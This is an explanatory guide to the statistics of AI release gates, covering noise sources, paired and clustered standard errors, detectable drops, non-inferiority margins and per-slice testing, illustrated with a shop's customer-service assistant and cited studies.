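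However, a frozen reference doesn't protect later gains. If the assistant improves from 84% to 92% on returns, a rule tied to the old score lets it fall back to 84%. Hamm and Zhang also tried raising the reference for a slice whenever a release set a new record. This protected gains well but produced the smallest average improvement, because so few edits passed. The old version also has to keep running, which is a practical difficulty because a provider may retire its model.

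With a *loss budget*, the shop might allow a total loss of three points a year and subtract each release's measured loss from it. The shop wouldn't need to keep the old version, but the measurement errors would add up. If each comparison has a standard error of one point and the errors are independent, the total after ten releases has a standard error of √10, or about 3.2 points, which is more than the whole budget. A direct comparison with the January version would have a standard error of about one point.

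*Periodic recertification* means running a full comparison with a fixed reference every few months. It costs less than doing so at every release, but a team that releases weekly and allows each release to score one point lower than the last could lose 13 points in a quarter before the next full comparison.

Comparing only the final version with the starting one can also miss temporary losses. Hamm and Zhang ran 30 trials with a real language model and no check on individual slices. In 13 of them, at least one deployed prompt scored more than 20 points below the starting level on one type of problem. All 13 had recovered by the final prompt, so a check at the end would have missed every case. In one trial, a single edit raised the average score from 39% to 61% while the geometry score fell from 29% to 8%.

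For very important slices, it seems best to compare every release with a frozen reference version. A loss budget is a fallback for when that version no longer runs.

### When apparent improvements are noise

A system can get worse even if every release must beat the last, because some measured improvements are luck. Hamm and Zhang tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model that solved maths problems and rewrote its own prompt. They started from a strong prompt, with an average score of 78%, so that few real improvements remained. For each of the 100 edits proposed in a run, they compared the new prompt with the current one on 300 fresh problems. They measured every deployed prompt on a separate set of 3,000 problems.

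The paper varies the minimum gain required of an edit. It calls this minimum a margin, but the term does not mean a tolerated loss here.

| Required gain | Accepted edits per run | Accepted edits that brought no real gain | Runs in which a deployed prompt was over 2 points worse than an earlier one | Average gain over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain above zero | 12.0 | 54 of 120 | 7 of 10 | 3.7 points |
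| One standard error | 3.9 | 9 of 39 | 0 of 10 | 3.4 points |
| Two standard errors | 1.2 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 10 | 1.3 points |

Requiring a gain of one standard error prevented the larger falls and barely lowered the final score. Requiring two standard errors lowered the score more, and in two of the ten runs no edit passed. The experiment used one small model and conditions designed to produce the failure, so a product team shouldn't expect the same rates.

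Hu and Tang ran similar experiments and found that stricter acceptance rules did not lead to better final scores than keeping whichever version scored higher. This is compatible with Hamm and Zhang's result, because the benefit in their experiment was fewer bad versions before the final one, which matters if each accepted version goes to users.

### A baseline chosen for its high score

An incumbent was often chosen because it outscored its rivals on the team's suite, so its stored score is probably too high. The same bias arises when a team tries 20 prompts on the same items and reports the best score.

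Hu and Tang studied systems that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the best replaced the current one if it scored higher on a fixed set of items. The final version's score on those items exceeded its accuracy on 600 unused items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

An inflated baseline can cause a false hold. If the shop's incumbent actually handles 81% of requests but scored 84% on the suite used to select it, a candidate that handles 83% will probably look worse. Scoring both versions on held-back items corrects for this. In Hu and Tang's study, 64 such items were enough to remove the bias in reported gains on average, but individual estimates were still off by about six points.

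### When the incumbent is too poor

Showing that a candidate is no worse than the incumbent is useful only if the incumbent is good enough to serve as a standard. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* makes this point about medical treatments. Where no credible standard exists, it recommends testing whether the new treatment is better.

If the incumbent is below the floor, does no better than the simple alternative or has never had a proper evaluation, an AI team should require the candidate both to beat the incumbent and to reach the floor.

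A candidate may beat the incumbent or meet the floor without doing both. Suppose the shop's incumbent had scored 60% and the candidate 70%, against a floor of 80%. Releasing the candidate would be an improvement, but customers would still have an inadequate assistant. The help-page search scored 83%, so the shop should switch to that, or send requests to staff, while it works on the assistant.

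## How small a change an evaluation can detect

In the shop's comparison with its incumbent, the candidate scored 86% and the incumbent 84%. Before acting on those two points, the team needs to know how much the scores would move if nothing had changed. This movement is *noise*, and it has four main sources:

- *Items.* Another sample of customers' requests might have been easier or harder.
- *Answers.* A language model can answer the same request well one time and badly the next.
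- *Graders.* A grading model can give the same reply different scores on different runs, and another grading model may be stricter throughout.
- *Test environment.* Slow servers or tight memory limits can make an agent fail a task that it would otherwise finish.

The choice of items counts as noise only if the items stand for a larger set. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed list of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all similar questions. If the shop tests the eight faults in its log, it cares only about those eight. But if it tests 500 requests from last month's chats to learn how the assistant will handle next month's, the result depends partly on which requests were picked. NIST points out that two models can differ clearly on a benchmark's questions without differing clearly on the larger set.

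### Comparing a system with itself

An *A/A test* puts the same version through a gate as both candidate and incumbent. Because the two are identical, any regression the gate reports is a false alarm. A team should run this test before using the gate for real decisions.

In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, ten times on the same 150 maths problems. Accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. Ten of the 45 pairs of runs differed by at least three points, so a rule that treated a three-point gap as a real change would have been wrong for 22% of the pairs. A statistical test that compared the runs problem by problem raised no false alarms.

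The null test that Kaplan recommends is a form of A/A test. Kaplan compared two samples of answers to questions about self-interest from each of 40 model set-ups. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40, which is what chance alone should produce.

Rerunning the same items does not measure the noise that comes from the choice of items. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, included that noise by comparing conversations from different people. They took logs from 1,136 users of a business-analysis agent and randomly split the users into two halves 4,000 times. Their first gate checked seven measures and treated every message as independent evidence. It raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, largely because a few heavy users could shift an overall rate.

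Ren and Ahn then counted users instead of messages and used half of the splits to set new alarm thresholds. On the other half, the gate raised a false alarm 4.5% of the time. The true rate may be slightly higher, since all the splits came from the same 1,136 people.

### Standard errors

The *standard error* of a score is the typical size of its chance error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out formulas that have shaped much current practice. If a system gets a share *a* of *n* independent items right, the standard error is

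√[ *a*(1 − *a*) / *n* ].

For items with partial credit, it is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √*n*.

Suppose the shop now has a suite of 500 items, sampled at random from real requests, and the incumbent gets 85% of them right. The standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500), or 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 82% to 88%.

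When the shop compares two versions, both scores contain errors. If each version answered its own sample of 500 items, the standard error of the difference would be

√( *SE*₁² + *SE*₂² ),

where *SE*₁ and *SE*₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. With both at 1.6 points, this comes to 2.3.

### Pairing the answers

The shop can do better by giving both versions the same 500 items and subtracting the scores item by item. A hard item then lowers both scores and mostly drops out of the comparison. The *paired standard error* is

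√[ variance of the item-by-item differences / *n* ].

For items marked right or wrong, each difference is +1, 0 or −1. If the versions are about equally accurate, the variance of these differences almost exactly equals the *churn*, the share of items on which one version is right and the other wrong. Suppose the shop's churn is 8%, or 40 items. The paired standard error is then √(0.08 / 500), or 1.3 points, compared with 2.3 without pairing. Pairing gives this extra precision without more test items, provided that the team has kept the result for every item.

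The 8% churn is an invented figure, and a team has to measure churn between its own versions. Until it has, it can use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For the shop, that would be 1.6 points, which corresponds to a churn of about 13%.

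*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library for such comparisons. McNemar's test, one of the library's methods, uses only the items whose results changed. If the candidate broke 25 of the shop's 40 changed items and fixed the other 15, its score would fall by two points. But a candidate as good as the incumbent would do at least that badly about 8% of the time, so the drop wouldn't be significant at the usual 5% level. It would be significant if the candidate broke 26 items and fixed 14.

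Published score tables rarely allow a paired analysis because they omit per-item results. Chandrahas reanalysed one that ranked nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Even with so many questions, after correcting for the number of comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models could have been due to chance. A paired analysis might have confirmed some of those gaps.

### Items that belong together

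The formulas so far assume that every item is separate evidence. Many suites break this assumption because they include several questions about one document, or one question translated into several languages. A model that misinterprets the document may get every question about it wrong.

Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*. A cluster is a group of related items. Let *SE* be the ordinary standard error, *x* an item's score and *m* the average score. The formula is

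√[ *SE*² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*xᵢ* − *m*)(*xⱼ* − *m*) ],

where the sum covers every pair of different items *i* and *j* in the same cluster, counted in both orders. If related items tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. For a comparison of two versions, the team uses the item-by-item differences in place of the scores.

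The correction can be large. Miller found that it roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It raised the error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on a set of maths questions in several languages, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 points on another reading test.

Suppose the shop's 500 items came from 100 chats with five questions each, and the differences within a chat had a correlation of 0.25. The variance would double, as if the suite had 250 independent items, and the paired standard error would rise from 1.3 to 1.8 points.

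### The smallest detectable drop

*Power* is the chance that a test will detect a real change of a given size. A gate mainly needs to detect losses, so the shop can use a one-sided test, which checks only for a drop. The shop accepts a 5% risk of stopping a candidate that is exactly as good as the incumbent, and it wants 80% power.

To keep false alarms to 5%, the shop should stop a candidate only if its measured score falls by more than 1.645 standard errors, or 2.1 points. A true loss of 2.1 points would cross that line only about half the time, because noise is as likely to make the measured drop smaller as larger. To cross it 80% of the time, the true loss has to be another 0.84 standard errors bigger. The smallest detectable drop is therefore

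(1.645 + 0.84) × standard error,

or about 3.1 points. Without pairing it would be 5.6. Miller and Kaplan use two-sided tests, which also look for gains, and for those the multiplier is 2.8.

Many teams would find a three-point loss unacceptable, so it's tempting to block any drop of more than one point. Here is what that rule would do with the shop's suite, next to the rule that limits false alarms to 5%:

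| True change in the candidate | Chance of stopping it if the limit is 1 point | Chance of stopping it if the limit is 2.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1 point | 5% | 1% |
| None | 19% | 5% |
| Loss of 1 point | 47% | 19% |
| Loss of 2 points | 76% | 47% |
| Loss of 3 points | 93% | 76% |

If the shop made 50 releases a year that left quality unchanged, the one-point rule would stop about ten of them. Engineers would probably learn to rerun the suite until it passed, which would let more bad versions through. The rule also passes more than half of the candidates that really are one point worse. To reduce both kinds of error, the shop needs a smaller standard error.

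Kaplan notes that halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. To detect a one-point drop with 80% power, the shop would need almost 5,000 questions.

A team can also measure what its gate detects by planting faults of known size. Ren and Ahn did this after their A/A test by altering the logs of half the users. With 80% power, the smallest rise in failed replies their gate could detect was 3.2 percentage points. The agent normally failed on 3.6% of messages, so the failure rate could nearly double before the gate reliably detected it. For the share of users who had to send a request again, the smallest detectable rise was 18.1 percentage points.

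### Repeating the answers

A team that can't write thousands of new items can have each version answer the existing ones several times and average the scores. This reduces noise from the answers but not from the choice of items. With *k* answers per item, the paired standard error becomes

√[ (item variance + answer variance / *k*) / *n* ].

In Miller's example for a single score, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Compared with using one answer per item, averaging two cuts the score's variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

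Repetition can help more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed much of the noise from the items. Wang analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that most of the remaining noise usually came from the answers. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the smallest statistically significant gap was 11 points without pairing or repetition and 2 to 4 points with both. Wang used only tests whose questions have correct answers and did not adjust for clusters, so the gains may differ for qualities such as politeness.

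Suppose three quarters of the shop's paired variance comes from random answers. Its options would then look like this:

| Design | Standard error of the difference | Smallest detectable drop |
|---|---|---|
| 500 items, unpaired | 2.3 points | 5.6 points |
| 500 items, paired, in groups of five | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 500 items, paired | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 500 items, paired, four answers each | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 items, paired | 0.6 | 1.6 |

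The last two designs require the same number of answers. New items give more precision than repeated answers, but somebody has to collect them and check their graders. A team that collects several answers per item must average them within each item before calculating the standard error, because answers to the same item aren't independent.

A planning estimate based only on an A/A test can understate the smallest change an evaluation can detect. Arnob calculated that five repeats would lower the smallest detectable change on the 150 maths problems from 8.15 points to 3.6. That holds for two copies of one model, whose scores differ only by chance. A real update also makes some items consistently easier or harder, and repeating the test doesn't remove that part of the noise.

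### Why not lower the temperature

The *temperature* setting controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. At zero, the model picks the most probable word each time, so its answers hardly vary. In Arnob's experiment, five runs at temperature zero differed by at most 0.67 points.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. For example, a model's chance of being right might range evenly from 0 to 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, it always gets a question right if that chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong if it was below. Its answers stop varying, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 before and after the change, but at temperature zero all of it comes from the choice of questions, so sampling more answers to the same questions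 can't reduce it.

Wang saw the same pattern in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise came from the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the items at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from one third to 100%, its average accuracy is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero. The shop's customers would still get 67% accuracy, so it should test at the temperature it uses in the product.

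### Noise from the grader

Standard errors usually don't account for the choice of grader. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, varied the grading model and the wording of its instructions as well as the items. In tests of safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small. In the safety test, which had 141 items and three grading models, differences between graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%.

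Adding items doesn't reduce this kind of error. Messing had grading models compare chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena and calculated 95% confidence intervals from one grader and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the average result across all the graders and prompts only 78% of the time, because the extra data made the estimate more precise only for that grader and prompt. In the safety test, using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost.

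These results seem to conflict with Kaplan's, in which the grader contributed only 2–16% of the noise, because Kaplan scored the same replies twice with one grader, whereas Messing switched between graders. A grader's strictness mostly cancels when the same grader scores both versions, so Messing's warning applies more directly when the shop checks a score against an absolute floor. The choice of grader also matters if the grader treats the two versions differently, as Fiedler found with Gemma and Qwen, but Messing's calculations don't measure that effect.

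Saberidokht reports in *From weeks to a day* that scores from Airbnb's single grading model drifted by about 1% between runs on the same data, while engineers were looking for improvements of only 1–3%. Another model wrote the grader's reference answers, and about three quarters of these changed whenever it generated them again.

The company decided against having the grader score each answer several times and taking a majority vote, because a vote returns the grader's most common score, which may be wrong. Repeated scoring helped find the examples on which the grader's scores varied, but it cost too much to use everywhere.

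More than half of the answers from different candidates were identical, so Airbnb began storing the reference answers and scores. If a new candidate gives an answer that the grader has already scored under the same settings, Airbnb reuses the stored score. This prevents identical answers from making two versions look different. However, each stored score is still a single draw from an inconsistent grader, and if it was wrong the first time, it stays wrong. Caching also doesn't reduce noise from the choice of items.

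### Noise from the test environment

An agent's test score depends partly on the computer it runs on. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same agent software on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different limits on memory and processing power. The score was six points higher with no limits than when the benchmark's recommended limits were strictly enforced. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under strict enforcement and 0.5% with no limits.

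With up to three times the recommended resources, the looser limits mainly prevented crashes, and the score barely changed. Beyond that, the test became easier because the agent could install large packages and run heavier programs, which let it solve tasks it couldn't solve before. On SWE-bench, which uses less memory, giving the agent five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of gaps of less than three points on public rankings of coding agents unless the set-ups are known to match.

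Many published error bars don't account for the choice of agent software. Messing reanalysed the Terminal-Bench 2.0 rankings, whose error bars reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Those error bars were enough to distinguish four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but no pair could be distinguished once Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and agent software.

More test items won't help if the test conditions always favour the same version. Suppose the shop tests its candidate on a quiet night and compares the result with the incumbent's score from a busy afternoon. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though it hasn't measured the effect. Kaplan found that one unchanged model's scores varied by up to about three points between server instances, nearly as much as the smallest drop the shop's suite can detect. So the shop should rerun the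 incumbent with every candidate, on the same machines and at the same time, instead of reusing its old score.

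## When a new version counts as no worse

Once the shop has measured the difference between two versions and its standard error, it still needs a rule for deciding whether to release. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares three rules that are easy to confuse. Let *L* be the measured loss (the incumbent's score minus the candidate's), *m* the margin and *SE* the standard error of the difference.

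- *Measured loss:* release if *L* ≤ *m*.
- *No detected harm:* release unless the test shows, with 95% confidence, that the loss is larger than the margin. In symbols, release if *L* − 1.645 × *SE* ≤ *m*.
- *Non-inferiority:* release only if the test shows, with 95% confidence, that the loss is no larger than the margin. In symbols, release if *L* + 1.645 × *SE* ≤ *m*.

The rules differ only in how they treat noise. The measured-loss rule ignores it. When noise makes the result inconclusive, the candidate passes under the no-detected-harm rule and fails under the non-inferiority rule.

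Zhang and colleagues consider a candidate with a true loss of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. Under the no-detected-harm rule, the team releases the candidate if its measured loss is at most 0.05 + 0.16, or 0.21. Measured losses scatter around 0.20, so this happens about 56% of the time. Under the non-inferiority rule, the candidate would have to score at least 0.11 higher than the incumbent. Its measured loss would then have to fall more than three standard errors below its true loss, which happens less than 0.1% of the time.

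The same calculation with other standard errors gives these chances of releasing the harmful candidate:

| Standard error | Measured loss | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 9% | Under 0.001% |
| 0.10 | 7% | 56% | 0.08% |
| 0.20 | 23% | 81% | 0.8% |
| 0.40 | 35% | 90% | 2% |

A noisier test makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass because harm is harder to detect, so a team could improve its candidate's chances by deleting test items. With a test so noisy that it is useless, the rule would release 95% of candidates, however bad they were. The non-inferiority rule never releases more than 5% of candidates whose loss exceeds the margin, provided the standard error is right.

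The shop's earlier rule, which stopped any candidate that scored more than 2.1 points below the incumbent, is a no-detected-harm rule with a margin of zero. It wrongly stops a candidate that is no worse at most 5% of the time, but about half the time it releases a candidate that is two points worse. To show non-inferiority with a one-point margin on the same 500 items, a candidate has to score at least 1.1 points above the incumbent. The shop's candidate scored two points higher, so it passes.

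The measured-loss rule also often fails when a candidate is close to the limit. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) studied the related question of how confident a model must be before software acts on its answer without human review. When they chose the confidence threshold from measured accuracy alone, it failed to achieve the promised accuracy reliably enough in 147 of 190 evaluations. A method that required statistical evidence achieved it reliably enough in all 190.

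Detecting harm is still useful when a change shouldn't affect the answers at all. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts McNemar's test to catch losses from changes that make a model cheaper to run. In one case, the test found a drop of 0.79 points to be statistically significant (p = 0.00002). Engineers who replace serving software with a faster version that does the same calculation have good reason to expect no loss, so they mainly need to catch mistakes. They have no such reason to expect this when they retrain a model.

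### Setting the margin

A non-inferiority result means little if the margin is too wide. In its *Power (sample size) calculators* for clinical trials, Sealed Envelope says the margin should be the largest clinically acceptable difference and shouldn't exceed the smallest benefit that the standard treatment reliably provides.

Both conditions are useful for AI systems. The shop handles 5,000 conversations a month, so each point lost gives another 50 customers a bad answer. The shop might accept 50 more vague replies about gift wrapping but not 50 more wrong refunds, which is a reason to set different margins for different slices. The shop's incumbent scored only one point more than the help-page search. With a two-point margin, a candidate could count as "no worse" than the incumbent and still do worse than the search, so the margin has to be under one point.

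A gain elsewhere can also justify a loss. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends non-inferiority tests for models that are cheaper, simpler or easier to interpret. Suppose a cheaper model would save the shop enough money for its staff to handle another 40 difficult conversations a month, or 0.8% of the total. A loss of up to 0.8 percentage points would then leave about as many customers with a good answer, though not exactly the same customers.

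*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) justifies its margin in a similar way. It allows compressed programming models to lose three points, which is less than the smallest gain from moving to a larger model (5.2 points). Testing other margins takes little work, and here it shows that the verdicts stay the same from 2.6 to 3.1 points but that a slightly larger margin would have changed one.

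Past variation is a weaker justification for a margin. If the incumbent's success rate already moves by half a point from week to week and nobody complains, a loss of half a point is probably tolerable. If the margin depends on noise in the test, a team that tests fewer items gets a larger margin, which brings back the weakness of the no-detected-harm rule. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), which tests image generators, sets the margin at the larger of a fixed share of a known improvement and twice the standard error of the original model's score, although the standard error did not affect the margins in that work. Zhang and colleagues advise basing the margin on what a loss would mean in use, not on how uncertain the candidate's score is.

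The team should also choose the margin before it sees the results. *PRISM* (2026) reports that a reviewer suggested a margin of seven points after the main results were in, and it labels the resulting analysis exploratory.

### Claims that a compressed model matches the original

Many published claims that a new version is no worse don't specify a margin. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights in fewer bits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and then announce that it performs as well as the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None had a margin declared in advance. Ten used words such as "negligible" without giving a number, and six cited a measured result. None of the sources published item-by-item results for the tasks in question, so outsiders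 couldn't run a paired test.

Singh doesn't call any of these claims false. Eleven included enough information for a numerical check, and ten of those used enough items for a two-point margin, according to Singh's estimates of churn.

Singh also gathered 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on a single task. The median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points. The median of the ratios for individual comparisons was lower, at 3.85. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right. In the most extreme case, the compressed model newly failed 34 of 198 geography questions and newly passed another 34.

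The comparisons came from a public leaderboard and one vendor, so they aren't a representative sample of compressed models. But the ratio was almost the same in both sources, even though the vendor's newer models had only about a third as much churn.

Churn can make a small difference in scores hard to interpret. Singh compared two compression methods on 1,000 maths problems. Their average scores differed by only 0.58 points, but 17.7% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to compress the model. In five of eight comparisons like this one, drawing a different sample changed which method scored higher.

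### How many items a certificate needs

Because churn determines the paired standard error, it also determines how many items a non-inferiority test needs. Setting the smallest detectable drop equal to the margin and solving for the number of items gives

*n* = ((*z*₁₋α + *z*₁₋β) × √churn / margin)².

Here *z*₁₋α is 1.645, for a 5% risk of passing a candidate whose true loss equals the margin. *z*₁₋β is 0.84, for an 80% chance of passing a candidate that is exactly as good as the incumbent. With the shop's churn of 8% and a margin of one point,

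*n* = (2.486 × 0.283 / 0.01)² ≈ 4,950.

A margin of two points would require only about 1,240 items. Certifying a candidate that is slightly worse takes more items. If the true loss is one point, it is only one point below the two-point margin, so the shop again needs about 4,950 items.

A harder test can need fewer items. For a two-point margin and the typical churn in Singh's data, the formula gives 2,164 items for MMLU, a broad exam, and 749 for GPQA, a more difficult science test. GPQA needs fewer because compression changed 4.8% of models' results on it, compared with 14.0% on MMLU.

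Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing items whose results are unlikely to change. They cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the items whose results did change. The smaller suite then needs a wider margin. If the shop removed half of its items and none of their results would have changed, a one-point loss on the full suite would appear as a two-point loss on the remaining items.

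Singh uses the formula for a slightly different claim, *equivalence*, which means that two models differ by less than the margin in either direction. Singh correctly explains in Appendix E.1 why 1.645 still applies, but keeps 0.84, which is too small. An equivalence test can fail because chance makes the candidate look either too weak or too strong. If the true difference is zero, each accounts for half of the 20% chance of failure, so the formula should use *z*₁₋β/₂, which is 1.28.

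*Some theory on equivalence trials* derives this version. NIVEDI, an Indian veterinary research institute, uses it in its *Sample Size Calculator* for the same reason. Penn State's *Sample Size and Power* uses *z*₁₋β for non-inferiority, as in the formula above.

The correction raises Singh's numbers by 39%, so the requirement for MMLU goes from 2,164 items to about 3,000. With 2,164 items, a test of equivalence would succeed about 60% of the time instead of 80%. Singh's finding that ten of the 11 evaluations were large enough may therefore be slightly optimistic. The original numbers are fine for a release gate, since a team rarely needs to block a candidate for scoring too high.

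### Slices

A higher average score can hide losses in particular subjects. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared successive versions of two small language models on 2,000 exam questions. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher overall than Llama 3 but got worse at physics, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but got worse at law.

A gate can guard against this by requiring non-inferiority in every slice. A team running 32 tests doesn't need to make each one stricter, as it would if it were looking for any significant result among many, because the candidate must pass them all. If the candidate is unacceptably bad in Spanish, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the Spanish test, and having to pass the other tests too can only lower its chance of release.

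Under the no-detected-harm rule, each additional slice adds another chance of a false alarm, so teams often require stronger evidence of harm in each slice. This makes a harmful candidate even easier to release.

Zhang and colleagues simulated both situations with a margin of two points and 512 items per slice. One slice lost 2.2 points and every other slice gained eight. Over 20,000 trials, the rules released this candidate at the following rates:

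| Slices | Measured loss | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 92.7% | 2.9% |
| 8 | 40.6% | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| 32 | 40.9% | 99.7% | 2.6% |

The harm in this simulation was only 0.2 points beyond the margin, so most of these false releases would have done little damage. But with 32 slices, the no-detected-harm rule would still release a candidate about half the time when a slice had lost about 4.6 points, more than twice the margin.

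Requiring every slice to pass increases false holds. Zhang and colleagues simulated a sound candidate that gained one point in every slice. With 512 items per slice, the non-inferiority rule released it 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With 2,048 items per slice, the rule released it essentially every time. Adding the unnecessary correction for the number of slices would have cut the release rate with eight slices and 512 items per slice from 69% to 16%.

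In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) of Spotify also concluded that tests that must all pass need no correction for false releases but do need more power. If ten independent tests each have an 80% chance of passing a sound candidate, all ten will pass only 11% of the time. For all ten to pass 80% of the time, each test needs about a 98% chance. With the shop's churn and a two-point margin, that requires about 2,740 items per slice, or more than 27,000 in total.

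Slices need fewer items when their results rise and fall together. In the simulation with 32 slices of 512 items each, the release rate for the sound candidate rose from 24% to 96% when the slices shared all of their random variation. Slices that are translations of the same questions might show a little of this effect.

The argument against a correction applies only when the shop makes a single decision about the whole candidate. If the shop wanted to publish a separate claim for each language, such as "no worse in Spanish", it would have ten chances to make a false claim and should correct for them.

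### Several candidates

Testing many candidates requires a correction, because each additional harmful candidate is another chance for one to pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 harmful candidates, each slightly worse than the margin allowed. A team that could release any candidate that passed an ordinary non-inferiority test released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

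The simulated candidates had independent scores, so the problem would be smaller with similar versions of one prompt.

Dividing the error rate makes each test harder to pass. A team can avoid this by testing only one candidate on its held-back items. It can also test several candidates in an order fixed in advance, each at the usual 5% level, and stop at the first failure. It may then release any candidate that passed.

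A repaired candidate counts as a new candidate. If the shop's candidate fails in Spanish and engineers adjust the prompt until it passes on the same items, the test's 5% error rate no longer applies to that pass. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the incumbent after a failure and using new items for the next attempt, unless the team planned for repeated testing from the start.

### Whether so cautious a gate is usable

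Zhang and colleagues tried their gate on a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Each of the ten digits was a slice, and the margin was three points. In five runs, they continued training the network on only the digits 0 to 4 so that it would forget the others, and average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 73.0%. In five more, they continued training it on all ten digits, and average accuracy rose to 95.9%. In each run, they blended the old and new weights to find a good candidate, then tested it with the gate. The gate kept the incumbent in all ten runs.

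We can learn little about the candidates from this, because the gate had only 35 to 37 test images per digit. It also used Hoeffding's inequality, a very cautious bound that doesn't account for how rarely two similar versions disagree. With 36 images per digit, a candidate had to beat the incumbent by about 38 percentage points on every digit, which is impossible when the incumbent is more than 90% accurate. For two equally good versions, the gate would need about 6,700 images per digit to bring the uncertainty within the margin.

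A less cautious test would need far fewer images, but 36 would still be too few. Even if the candidate failed no image that the incumbent got right, the true rate of new failures could be as high as 8% by the 3/*n* rule. Ruling out a three-point loss this way takes about 100 images per digit.

The gate is much easier to pass when the candidate is better than the incumbent. With a one-point margin, the shop needs about 4,950 items to certify a candidate that is exactly as good as the incumbent, but only about 550 for one that is two points better. Most false holds therefore affect candidates that offer users little improvement. That is acceptable unless the candidate has another advantage, such as a lower cost or a fix for a dangerous fault.

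Teams that control a model's weights may be able to release part of an update. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that harmed one of eight slices, each with 2,048 items. Blending two parts of the model in different proportions produced a releasable version in 97.5% of trials, with no harmful releases in 4,000. However, blending kept only 42% of the full update's average gain, and they had designed the example so that blending would work. They haven't shown that the method helps with large language models.

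Most product teams can't realistically certify dozens of slices at every release. It seems more practical to require non-inferiority for the overall score and for a few slices where a loss would do serious harm, such as refunds or safety advice. Teams could apply the measured-loss rule to the other slices and report those as not certified.

### When one new failure should block a release

A candidate that passes in every slice will still fail some items that the incumbent passed, so a rule against any new failures would block almost every release. With 8% churn, the results change on 40 of the shop's 500 items. If the two versions are equally good, about 20 of those changes are new failures. Hamm and Zhang cite research on systems that edit themselves, in which edits that raised the average broke 2.5% to 43% of the items that the current version had solved.

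Many apparent changes are also noise. Cacioli had each model answer every question ten times, then compared the results for the two Llama versions with those from single runs at temperature zero. In the single runs, 329 items appeared to change, but the repeated answers showed no reliable change in 83 of them. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 items that changed according to the repeated answers.

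These counts are approximate because Cacioli used the same threshold for every item. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores over ten attempts will differ enough to count as a "reliable" change about half the time. But many of the changes were too large for chance to explain. Among the Llama items that counted as changed, the typical shift was five answers out of ten.

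The shop should therefore run both versions several more times on any item that newly fails, and count every attempt. If the incumbent passes ten out of ten and the candidate passes three, the candidate is almost certainly worse on that item. Whether that should block the release depends on what the item represents.

A confirmed failure should block the release if even one such answer would be unacceptable, for example if the assistant reveals another customer's address. Better answers about parcels don't make up for that. A failure should usually also block the release if other software depends on the answer. If the candidate writes order numbers in a format that the refund system can't read, every refund will fail, even though only one item in the suite fails. Several new failures with the same cause should usually block it too, because they suggest a fault that affects many inputs outside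 the suite.

Other confirmed failures can go on the list of known faults while the release goes ahead. For example, most customers will benefit from a candidate that handles returns better, even if it no longer suggests the best wrapping paper.

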